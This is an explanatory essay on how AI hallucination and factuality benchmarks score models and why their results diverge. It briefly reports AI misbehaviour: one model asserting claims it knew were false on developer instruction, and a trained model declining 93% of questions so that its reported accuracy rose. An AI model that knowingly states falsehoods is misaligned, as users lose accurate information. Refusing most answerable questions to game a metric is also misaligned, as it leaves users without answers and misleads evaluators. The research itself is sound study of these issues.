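Some errors are unavoidable in a model that has only learned to imitate text. Kalai and his colleagues prove this in the OpenAI paper by using the model as a classifier. They take a mix of statements, half valid and half false, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice the classifier's error rate. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned a particular birthday can't tell the right date from the wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20%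 of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and his colleagues argue that developers discourage this by the way they score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess that might be right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined use this scoring. The tenth, WildBench, may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains an invented detail.

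They propose that each question come with a confidence target *t*. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average gain from answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. An error costs 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper prints 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted points for wrong answers in a similar way. Because the target is part of the question, an evaluator can raise it and see whether the model abstains more.

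The proof shows that the incentive exists but doesn't measure how much of the guessing it causes. Kalai and his colleagues don't test whether models guess less when the scoring changes. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of the SimpleQA questions, so a developer can evidently train a cautious model even while most tests reward guessing.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument and adds another cause. Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of answers, and raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so the model learns to sound sure whether or not it is right. If this effect is strong, changing how tests score abstention won't be enough to correct it.

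The argument about scoring also applies only partly to long answers, where a model can leave out a doubtful detail and keep the rest. Scoring on factual precision alone rewards leaving it out, while F1@K can reward including the guess.

### AA-Omniscience: 6,000 short questions

The widest current comparison of how commercial models choose between answering and abstaining uses short answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, tests models on 6,000 questions covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A program writes the questions from authoritative sources and filters out those that are ambiguous or too easy. The models have no web access. The testers tell them to answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

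A Gemini model sorts the replies into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while a reply that the model isn't certain counts as an abstention. Three measures follow:

- accuracy = correct / all questions
- net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions
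- hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + abstained)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among replies that were not fully correct. It does not measure the share of all answers that are wrong. The net score deducts one point per error, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%.

When Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models in 2025, only three had a net score above zero, which is what a model would get by refusing every question. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate (36%) but made fewer errors, and it had the best net score, 4.8.

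Net scores have since risen enormously, even though the company has removed questions that had become too easy. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting in first place, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The other figures follow from these two:

1. Wrong answers make up 79 − 67 = 12% of all replies.
2. Replies that were not fully correct make up 100 − 79 = 21%.
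3. The hallucination rate is 12 / 21, or about 57%.

When the model with the best net score lacks the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time. The true rate could be between 51% and 63% because the published scores are rounded. Abstentions and partly correct answers made up 9% of all its replies.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, has a hallucination rate of 4%. It therefore gives wrong answers to at most 4% of all questions, about a third of Fable 5.2's share. But it also knows less, or answers less often. Its net score is no higher than 64, the third-best on the list, so with a 4% hallucination rate its accuracy can't be much above 65%.

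### Why neither number ranks the models

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, and a model that refused every question would score 0%. Learning more can even raise the rate. In every hundred questions, Fable 5.2 gets 12 wrong and abstains or is only partly right on 9, so its hallucination rate is 12 out of 21, or 57%. If it learned the answers to 5 of those 9 questions, it would make no additional errors, but its rate would rise to 12 out of 16, or 75%.

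The net score avoids this problem, but it assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. The table applies the penalties from OpenAI's confidence targets to Fable 5.2 and to an invented model with 60% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate.

| Points lost per error | Confidence target | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Invented cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 79 | 60 |
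| 1 | 50% | 67 | 58 |
| 3 | 75% | 43 | 55 |
| 9 | 90% | −29 | 46 |

Fable 5.2 is the better choice for someone who can easily check each answer, but it might be worse than no model for someone who can't check and would be harmed by an error. This judgment may be too harsh, since Fable 5.2 might have abstained more if the instructions had mentioned a larger penalty for errors. Repeating the test with several stated targets would show whether it adjusts how often it abstains.

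Artificial Analysis marks Fable 5.2's score "Default Fallback", so the score may include answers from another model, as some scores for Claude Fable 5 did. In the company's main set of ten tests, about 8% of Fable 5's tasks went to Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports the same contrast between the two measures for Fable 5, which ranked first for net score but 15th for its hallucination rate.

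Newer models do not always abstain more. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions without web access. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If that score is right answers minus wrong ones, the extra answers were right a little less than half the time. Mythos 5.1 was also more willing to assert claims it knew to be false when a developer instructed it to and it judged the harm to be low. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so Fable 5.1 probably changed in the same way. The 5.2 versions replaced both 5.1 models in November 2026.

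### Invented items and obscure real ones

In the 350-question experiment by Fan and colleagues, models also abstained more often on questions about invented artworks and papers than on questions about obscure real ones. The questions covered, for example, the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar, and the gallery that represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", an invented work. A test that used only invented items would exaggerate how often models abstain when they don't know the answer, because most users' questions concern things that exist.

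GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning than without, especially on obscure real items, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less with reasoning. Fan and colleagues suggest that effective reasoning makes a model more aware of the limits of its knowledge.

They also found that models abstained far more often on these short questions than in HalluHard's long answers. The comparison is loose because the long questions ask for explanations with sources rather than a single obscure fact. A fair comparison would ask for the same facts in both formats. Still, a model could have lowered its failure rate on the long legal answers by expressing doubt, because Fan and colleagues instruct the claim extractor for those answers to skip hedged statements.

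### UNCLE: the same facts in short and long answers

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *UNCLE*. Their benchmark has about 4,000 prompts that require long answers about people, companies, films, diseases and objects in space. Each prompt lists the facts to cover, such as a film's director, release date and running time, and each fact also has its own short question. There are more than 20,000 short questions, with reference answers from Wikidata.

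The procedure separates what a model knows from what it writes:

1. Ask the model each short question five times. If at least one reply is right, count the fact as known, and otherwise as unknown.
2. Ask for the long answer, and each short answer again, with the instruction "You should express uncertainty for any aspect you are unsure about."
3. Have GPT-4o mark each fact in the reply as right, wrong or uncertain.

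A perfect model would correctly state every fact it knows and express doubt about every fact it doesn't. The ten models that Yang and colleagues tested, all from 2023 or 2024, almost never expressed doubt. The table shows five of them. The second column is calculated from the published scores, which imply two different values for Claude.

| Model, long answers | Facts it didn't know | Unknown facts on which it expressed doubt | Expressed doubts that concerned unknown facts |
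|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6.0% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24% | 2.1% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% or 25% | 1.0% | 8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 23% | 0.8% | 40% |
| Qwen2 7B | 51% | 4.0% | 58% |

In long answers, GPT-4 expressed doubt about 6% of the facts it didn't know, the highest share of any model. If a model expressed doubt at random, the last column would match the second. GPT-4's columns nearly match, so its doubts contained practically no information about what it knew. Claude's doubts were apparently worse than random. Llama's doubts corresponded better to what it didn't know, but it hardly expressed any.

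UNCLE's rule for known facts makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. It counts a fact as known even if the model got it right only once in five attempts. Expressing doubt about such a fact seems reasonable, but UNCLE scores it as a mistake.

Eight of the ten models expressed doubt about a larger share of unknown facts in short answers than in long ones, but no model exceeded 5.4% even in short answers. These older models guessed in both formats. UNCLE's results are therefore weak evidence about newer models such as gpt-5-thinking-mini, which readily abstains on short questions and may or may not do so in long answers.

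### Training small models to express doubt

Much the same team had already proposed a remedy in *LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They trained two small open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on corrected versions of the models' own answers. A stronger model split each answer into claims, checked them, rewrote some of the refuted ones as doubts, such as "I am not sure when she was born," and put the answer back together. The small models learned first from these corrected answers, then from pairs of answers, one with doubt in the right places and one with doubt about correct facts.

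The table shows the average number of claims per answer for Mistral 7B before and after training. WildHallu covers subjects that came up in real conversations with chatbots.

| Prompts | Right claims | Wrong claims | Expressed doubts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 17.7 → 12.3 | 27.9 → 6.5 | 6.3 |
| LongFact | 28.4 → 21.8 | 4.6 → 2.1 | 5.4 |
| WildHallu | 20.8 → 18.9 | 8.3 → 3.5 | 4.5 |

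Factual precision on biographies rose from 39% to 65%. The average biography lost 21 wrong claims but gained only 6 expressions of doubt, so most of the improvement must have come from leaving claims out. Yang and colleagues describe the answers as still comprehensive. That is fair for WildHallu, where the model dropped about 2 correct claims along with 5 wrong ones. On LongFact, it dropped nearly 7 correct claims along with 2 or 3 wrong ones, which many readers would consider a bad trade.

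Telling an untrained model to express uncertainty worked less well on biographies. Mistral still made 22 wrong claims per biography, and its doubts were often too vague to help, such as saying it had no detailed information about someone's early life. The trained models more often named the missing detail, typically a date. People who compared the answers found them most helpful when the researchers aimed for doubt in about 20% of the claims, and less helpful and less fluent at 60%. So raters don't always prefer a confident answer, at least when the doubts are few and specific.

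UNCLE tests such training more strictly, because the prompt specifies which facts the answer has to cover. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on either short or long answers, using a method like LoGU's for the long ones.

| Training of Llama 3 8B | Doubt about unknown facts, long answers | Known facts stated correctly, long answers | Doubt about unknown facts, short answers | Known facts stated correctly, short answers |
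|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 82% | 2% | 89% |
| On short answers | 13% | 74% | 39% | 80% |
| On long answers | 41% | 58% | 71% | 61% |

Training on long answers made the model express doubt far more often, but it also correctly stated only 58% of the facts it knew, down from 82%. The published scores imply that it expressed doubt about roughly 17% of the known facts and 41% of the unknown ones, so its doubt was only a weak sign that it didn't know a fact. The share of facts it handled correctly, either by stating a known fact correctly or by expressing doubt about an unknown one, barely changed, from 50.7% to 51.1%.

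Training on short answers had much less effect on long ones. The model learned to express doubt about 39% of unknown facts when asked about them one at a time, but only 13% when it had to write about several in one paragraph. If larger models behave the same way, a low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is weak evidence that a model will be cautious when writing a biography. None of the studies described here makes this comparison for Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2.

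### Calibration-Aware Generation

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method called Calibration-Aware Generation. It trains reasoning models to privately label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then base the final answer on the reliable steps. When reasoning about Ellingsen, a model might generate steps about both Bergen and Copenhagen, label the Copenhagen step unreliable, and mention only Bergen in its reply.

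The training examples come from the model's own answers to 5,000 questions:

1. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step.
2. A step gets the label "reliable" if the share of supported claims reaches a chosen threshold.
3. GPT-5 rewrites the final answer to remove or soften anything that came from an unreliable step, without adding facts.
4. The model learns to produce both the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer.

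The smaller models also receive further training in which a larger model guides them. After training, no search or separate checker is necessary.

Luo and colleagues switched some of the labels to test whether they influence the answer. Answers became longer when unreliable steps were marked as reliable, and shorter when reliable steps were marked as unreliable. This is direct evidence that a model's own reliability labels can affect its answer as it writes. In their tests, the trained models' labels also matched the facts better than an untrained model's judgments of the same kind.

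Calibration-Aware Generation improved results on all five sets of prompts for long answers. The average VeriScore F1@K rose from 67.5 to 73.1 for Qwen3-14B and from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains were largest on biographies, where Qwen3-14B rose from 43.5 to 54.7. Training Qwen3-14B to refuse whole requests when unsure lowered its average to 44.2, because this discarded correct claims along with wrong ones. Giving the models retrieved documents helped much more than either method. With retrieval, the untrained Qwen3-14B scored 87.6 on biographies, and Calibration-Aware Generation added only another 2 points.

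The final answers of the three Qwen3 models became 56% to 63% shorter, while their reasoning became at most 13% shorter. Luo and colleagues report that the answers didn't become less informative overall, but F1@K can't fully establish this. If K is 30, an answer cut from 60 supported claims to 30 has the same recall. VeriScore supplied the training labels and also scored the results, so some of the gain may come from the models learning to write claims that VeriScore marks as supported. All five models are open-weight and have at most 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much the method would help a commercial model that already omits many doubtful claims.

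Leaving out a claim also tells the reader less than expressing doubt about it. Someone who reads only that Ellingsen was a botanist from Bergen can't tell whether the model had no information about where she studied, could have made a good guess, or left it out as unimportant.

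## How much do the results change with the evaluation settings?

OpenAI reports that GPT-5-thinking, with web search off, got between 1.1% and 1.4% of its claims wrong on LongFact. Fan and colleagues measured an average failure rate of 64.8% for the same model on HalluHard, also with search off. The results differ because the two groups asked different questions, gave the model different instructions and defined a wrong claim differently.

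### From 1% to 65%

LongFact's questions are mostly about well-documented subjects, while HalluHard's are about the contents of particular papers and clinical guidelines. Amatya and colleagues roughly measured the effect of the questions alone by scoring one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on two sets of prompts with the same extractor, verifier and search engine. The web supported 35% of its claims in biographies and 62% in answers to general factual requests. The gap was smaller for GPT-5-thinking in OpenAI's tests, with error rates of 1.1% on broad concepts and 3.7% on biographies. Song and colleagues tested 16 models on six kinds of prompt in 2024 and found that a model's score on one kind of prompt did not necessarily match its score on another.

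The required citations probably matter more. In an ordinary long answer, a model can stick to facts it remembers well. It has less choice when it must cite sources, because it has to supply a title, a year and often a page number for whatever it has just written. SimpleQA questions similarly require one particular detail each, and gpt-5-thinking got 40% of them wrong without search.

HalluHard's legal prompts ask for "pinpoint cites", meaning the exact page or subsection, and its judge fails a reference if any detail is wrong. The judge's instructions forbid correcting even obvious typos. If a reference has six details and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, about a quarter of its references will fail.

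The third difference is what counts as wrong. In Song and colleagues' sample of 320 hand-labelled claims, the search results contradicted 2.8% and were inconclusive for another 42%. The error rate is therefore 2.8% if only contradicted claims count as wrong, but 45% if all unsupported claims do. OpenAI's grader for GPT-5 is close to the first definition, since it can mark a claim as unsure.

HalluHard's judge is stricter than the second kind because the source that the model cited has to support the whole claim itself. If a claim has four parts and the source has an independent 85% chance of supporting each one, the claim has a 48% chance of failing.

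A few of the judge's rules are lenient. A claim doesn't count as a hallucination if the source's web page won't load, or if the model writes that it needs to check the source's contents. The extractor also skips statements without a citation, so a model that doesn't follow the instruction to cite leaves fewer claims to check.

Without programming, the only field that Fan and colleagues scored by whole answers, GPT-5-thinking's average would be 72.7% instead of 64.8%.

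None of these studies scored the same GPT-5-thinking answers under both sets of rules, so they don't show how much of the gap of more than 60 points comes from each of the three causes. The SimpleQA result suggests that asking for specific details can account for a large part of the gap, even when only false answers count as wrong.

### Refused questions

Evaluators also have to decide what to do when a model declines to answer. Tu and colleagues discarded these replies before scoring, and the share they discarded varied widely among the six 2024 models they tested.

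| Model | Biographies discarded | Claims per remaining biography |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 42.0% | 41.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30.0% | 67.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 17.2% | 45.9 |
| GPT-4 | 12.0% | 60.8 |
| Mistral Large | 5.0% | 48.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.4% | 44.8 |

The evaluation therefore excluded 210 of the 500 people for Claude 3 Opus and 2 for Mixtral. The people Claude declined to write about were presumably the more obscure ones, so its score covers an easier group. Tu and colleagues may also have drawn each model's random sample of 100 biographies separately, in which case Claude's and Mixtral's samples would have only about 20 people in common.

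Suppose a model gets 90% of its claims right on 58 well-known people and 66% on 42 obscure ones, and every biography has equal weight.

| What the model does | How the evaluator treats refusals | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Declines the 42 obscure people | Leaves them out | 90% |
| Writes all 100 biographies | None to treat | 80% |
| Declines the 42 obscure people | Counts each as zero | 52% |

The model's factual knowledge is the same in all three rows. A fairer comparison with a model that never declines would include only the 58 people both models wrote about and report the refusal rate separately.

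A more extreme, real case comes from KnowRL, a training method that gives a model 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Declining therefore scores higher on average whenever the model's chance of being right is below two-thirds. Amatya and colleagues used 500 SimpleQA questions to test the model that KnowRL's developers released. Its reported accuracy, which leaves out declined questions, rose from 2.0% before the training to 5.7% after it. But the number of right answers fell from 9 to 2, and the share of questions it declined rose from 10% to 93%.

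The results also depend on how replies with no checkable claims are counted. A model trained with another method, FAITH, often answered general factual requests with about one word, so VeriScore had no claims to extract. The model's precision was 10% when those replies were counted as zero and 78% when they were left out.

Evaluators need a rule even to recognize a refusal. Tu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I don't have" and "I apologize". In Amatya and colleagues' study, a model asked about a humorist called Shaolin began with "I'm not sure if I have any information" and then described the Shaolin Temple in China. The evidence supported at least 84% of the claims in that reply. Its opening is not on Tu and colleagues' list of phrases, so their filter could count such a reply as an answer.

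### The target number of claims

F1@K depends on K, the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. For example, an answer with 36 supported claims out of 40 has a precision of 90%, and an answer with 64 out of 80 has a precision of 80%.

| K | 36 of 40 supported | 64 of 80 supported |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 41 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

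The shorter answer scores higher at any K below 41, and the longer one at any K above it. Both cases occur in practice, since Song and colleagues used a K of 32 for LongFact prompts and *FactAlign* used 100.

VeriScore's K also depends on which models are tested. In one of Amatya and colleagues' comparisons, 5 of the 12 models were versions of FAITH, whose biographies averaged about three words, which lowered K for biographies to 5. With a single ordinary model in the pool, K was 29. The same biographies from the untrained model scored 0.44 when K was 5 and 0.33 when K was 29.

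The ranking changed less than the scores. The same method came first at every K, probably because all the models except FAITH wrote answers with similar numbers of claims. A change in K is most likely to reorder models whose answers differ a lot in length. The top method's lead was small, though, and when one more training run raised K for biographies from 20 to 23, its lead over the untrained model was no longer statistically significant. That had been the only significant gain in the main comparison, apart from a result due to FAITH's one-word answers.

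### How finely to split an answer

The reply about Ellingsen had a precision of 71% when divided into seven checkable claims. Scoring whole sentences instead would lower this to 33%, since only the first of its three sentences is fully supported. Splitting the claims further would raise it above 71%. For example, "She studied at the University of Copenhagen" contains the supported claim that she went to university. "A Norwegian botanist" contains two supported claims, and the statement that she spent eleven summers collecting mosses on Svalbard contains three.

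| How the reply is split | Supported | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Claims as in the original table | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Smallest possible claims | 9 of 11 | 82% |

Splitting a sentence into more claims tends to raise precision because most errors concern one detail, and the rest of the sentence then counts as several correct claims.

The choice of extraction instructions can also make the verdicts less accurate. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) tested one small extractor with FActScore's instructions and then with VeriScore's, keeping the verifier the same. The test texts ranged from single sentences to whole answers. The extractor produced an average of 22.9 claims per text with FActScore's instructions and 8.3 with VeriScore's. Agreement with human labels was 65.5 with FActScore's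 instructions and 69.8 with VeriScore's, measured by an F1 score that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported texts. This score is unrelated to F1@K.

Part of the reason is the rule for combining verdicts. Magomere and colleagues count a text as supported only if all its claims are, at least for the shorter texts, so each extra claim gives the verifier another chance to wrongly reject a correct text. In one set of sentences by ChatGPT, FActScore's instructions yielded about 11 claims per sentence and VeriScore's about 3. If the verifier has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each correct claim, independently of the others, a correct sentence passes 57% of the time when split into 11 claims and 86% of the time when split into 3. Factual precision is less affected, because a wrongly flagged claim reduces the number of supported claims by only one.

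Splitting too little may be just as bad. A method that mostly left the texts whole, producing 1.7 claims per text on average, scored 65.9, but it also used different models, so the score may not reflect the splitting alone. The best result, 71.8, came from an extractor that Magomere and colleagues had trained for the task, which produced 8.1 claims per text.

FActScore's instructions did better than VeriScore's in one of the six tests, which used long answers from Microsoft Copilot. They produced 73 claims per answer there, compared with 28 for VeriScore's. But balanced accuracy was between 50% and 52% with both sets of instructions, about what random guessing would achieve.

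### Whether to split at all

A judge can also assess an answer as a whole. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave language models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked them to label the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. Zhang tested three instructions. The first was to split the candidate into claims and check each against the reference. The second was to consider correctness and completeness without splitting anything. The third was to split the reference and check whether the candidate covers each part.

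The table shows how often the judges gave the right label on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose reference answers cover several interpretations. Half of the candidates were exact copies of the reference, and the rest covered only half of its answers.

| Judge | Splits the candidate | Reads it whole | Splits the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
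| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% |

Splitting the candidate answer into claims did worst because the list of claims doesn't include what the answer leaves out. With this method, GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of the incomplete answers, compared with 87% when it split the reference answer. In a smaller test, splitting the candidate still did worse than judging the whole answer, even when the instructions mentioned completeness.

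On TruthfulQA, where the bad candidates contradict the reference, splitting the candidate was instead 0.5 to 3.3 points more accurate than reading it whole. The difference was statistically significant for only two of the four judges.

The ranking on ASQA also depends on what "supported" means. For a question about the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution, one candidate gives only the date of ratification, December 6, 1865. The reference also covers the amendment's passage, and the benchmark labels the candidate "partially supported". Zhang relabelled 60 candidates from the study's three datasets and changed nine from "partially supported" to "supported" because everything they said was correct, though incomplete. With the new labels, splitting the candidate came first for every judge and splitting the reference came last. But splitting the candidate beat whole-answer judging by only one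 or two candidates out of 60, and Zhang alone assigned the new labels.

These judges were given the reference, so the test leaves out the search for evidence, which is much of the difficulty in practice. It does support splitting the answer to measure factual precision and splitting a reference to measure factual recall. A tool that only splits the answer will miss important omissions, however good its verifier is.

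### Evidence and verifier

Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies twice with the same verifier, once against web search results and once against passages from the subject's Wikipedia article. The untrained model's precision was 35% with the web results and 14% with Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web results supported, and almost no others.

Some of that fall could come from wrong verdicts rather than missing evidence, since the two human annotators confirmed only about three-quarters of the Wikipedia verdicts. If that rate held for all the claims, the corrected precision would be about 30%. The same rough correction would raise the web figure to about 57%, so a gap of more than 20 points would remain.

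Changing the evidence also changed the ranking. Two trained models that scored slightly below the untrained one with web evidence scored above it with Wikipedia, one of them by a statistically significant margin. In another test, however, the published *FactAlign* model beat its starting model with both kinds of evidence, by 2.7 points with web search and by 3.1 points with a copy of Wikipedia from December 2021. The difference between two models scored in the same way can change less than either score, but this isn't guaranteed when the models score similarly.

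Accuracy scores also depend on how many search results the verifier reads. In Song and colleagues' study, annotators found the first search result useful for 36% of claims and the tenth for 13%. A tool that reads only one result will therefore miss support that a tool reading ten would find, although each extra result contributes less.

Changing the judge can change many individual grades without changing the total much. When Amatya and colleagues regraded the TruthfulQA replies with an open-weight judge instead of GPT-4o, up to a third of the grades changed, but each model's accuracy rose by only 2 to 6 points, so most of the changes must have cancelled out. The two trained models that scored far below the rest under GPT-4o still did, while the top two models, which had been about a point apart, swapped places. On SimpleQA, where the right answers are short and specific, the two judges gave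 nearly identical totals.

Evaluations can disagree more about long answers. For example, FActScore's two recommended verifiers scored GPT-4 at 73% and 60%. When a model judges its own claims, the results also depend on the answer options, as ChatGPT's responses to "none of the above" showed.

### Requested length

Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's precision fell from 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in 500-word biographies. How much this drop matters depends on what the evaluator counts. The table assumes ten claims per 100 words, about the density that Amatya and colleagues measured in one model's answers, and uses VeriScore's K for biographies, which is 26.

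| | 100 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10 | 50 |
| Precision | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Unsupported claims | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| F1@26 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

The short biography scores slightly better on precision and much better on the number of unsupported claims, but the long one scores much better on F1@26. A developer could choose any of these three measures and report it accurately.

Ranking models by precision alone would have put the FAITH model first, even though its biographies were three words long. Its precision was 37%, the highest in the study, against 35% for the untrained model. But its F1@20 was about 0.04, against 0.37 for the untrained model.

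A request for detail, like the one in LongFact's prompts, can therefore make two tests of the same model hard to compare, and so can a limit on output length. Amatya and colleagues stopped long answers at 1,024 tokens (several hundred words), so their results can't show what a model would do with more space.

### Reasoning effort

Many current models let the user choose how much they reason before answering. Fan and colleagues varied this setting for two models on HalluHard's legal questions.

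| Model | Reasoning effort | Failure rate | Claims checked | Different sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 1,267 | 647 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8% | 1,449 | 798 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5% | 1,472 | 882 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7% | 1,477 | 920 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 1,184 | 734 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7% | 1,389 | 895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8% | 1,454 | 1,073 |

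A little reasoning helped GPT-5.2 a lot. With more reasoning, the rate rose by about 5 points and then fell by about 8. Each rate has a margin of error of at least 2 points, and more if errors cluster within conversations, so some of this rise and fall is probably noise. Claude Opus 4.5's rate hardly changed, although it cited many more sources at high effort than at low effort.

The gap between GPT-5.2-thinking and Opus 4.5 depends on the setting. They are tied at their lowest settings, but GPT-5.2 leads by 19 points at their highest. HalluHard's main results use each model's default, which is medium for GPT-5.2 and high for Opus 4.5, and show GPT-5.2 leading by 11 points on legal questions. The default results are more relevant to someone who never changes the setting, and the highest-setting results are more relevant to someone who will pay for the best answer.

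For the newest models, the differences between the higher effort settings look smaller. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.2 a net score of 64 at high effort, 65 at the next setting and 67 at the maximum. The share of right answers rises from 77% to 79%, and the share of wrong answers stays at about 12% or 13%. The questions in this test have short answers, so the effect on long answers could be larger.

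### The same test on another date

The questions in a benchmark can change even when its name doesn't. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions from AA-Omniscience that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell. The company notes that the models had not got worse.

Revising a test can lower one of its measures and leave another unchanged. Suppose a model answers 4,800 of 6,000 questions correctly and 600 wrongly, and abstains on 600. Its net score is 70. If the revision removes 1,000 questions the model answered correctly, it has 3,800 right answers and 600 wrong ones out of 5,000, so its net score drops to 64. Its hallucination rate stays at 50%, because that rate only covers questions the model didn't get right.

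LongFact has changed more. A language model wrote its prompts, and anyone can have a model write a new set. Amatya and colleagues used a set generated in 2026 instead of the 2024 original, and report that this shifted a model's scores by about 19 points even though its weights were identical. That is seven times the gain they measured for *FactAlign* on the same prompts.

Scores still vary somewhat even when the benchmark stays the same. When Amatya and colleagues repeated the scoring of one model, the confidence interval was 7 points wide. When they scored two models in the same session, on the same 190 prompts, the interval for the difference was 2.9 points wide (1.3 to 4.2). It was narrower partly because they used more prompts. Comparing the models prompt by prompt should also help, because a hard prompt lowers both scores.

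A chatbot's answer can also change from one day to the next. In 2026, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's staff marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. They found accurate answers to many of the questions, but also a handful of clear inconsistencies, including one model that stopped giving a coherent answer. Some chatbots also presented outdated figures or policies as current. Such an answer may have been right when the model learned it, so an answer can become wrong even if the model doesn't change.

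With so few questions, testing on a single day can be misleading. If a chatbot has an 80% chance of answering each of 22 questions correctly, its score on any given day will usually be between 14 and 21. Someone who saw only those two scores could wrongly conclude that the company had replaced the model.

Companies sometimes dispute which product a test measured. In August 2026, Full Fact published a separate analysis of how chatbots handled false claims, along with the companies' replies. OpenAI objected that testing through the API did not reproduce the usual ChatGPT experience. Google said that the test had used outdated Gemini models, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. Google ran that check after Full Fact had contacted it, so the two tests differed in date as well as in model and means of access. The objection is still reasonable,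 but outsiders can't easily avoid the problem. Full Fact notes that it can't tell which version of a chatbot people are using in an app or online.

### What to state beside a score

Fan and colleagues list the reasoning effort, release date and, where known, training cutoff of every model they tested, and they publish many of their instructions to the models and the judge. This makes it possible to work out why their numbers are so high. Amatya and colleagues recommend that studies report claim counts and abstention rates next to every score. For a reader to compare two factuality scores, both reports need to state:

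- the exact model version, the test dates, and whether the test used the app or the API
- the reasoning effort, whether the model could search the web, and any fallback to another model
- the version of the prompt set, how the evaluator chose the subjects, and the full instructions, including any request for length, detail or citations
- how the evaluator recognized refusals and replies without claims, how many there were for each model, and whether they count as zero or drop out
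- the claim extractor and its instructions, the average number of claims per answer, and whether the evaluator checked all of them or a sample
- the evidence source and its date, how many results the verifier read, and whether it saw snippets or full documents
- the verifier's version and its measured error rates on claims like those in the test
- what counts as wrong: a contradicted claim, an unsupported one, or one that the cited source doesn't fully support
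- the formula, including K and how the evaluator chose it, and whether it averages over claims, answers or fields
- the number of runs, the margin of error, and the scores on prompts that all the models answered
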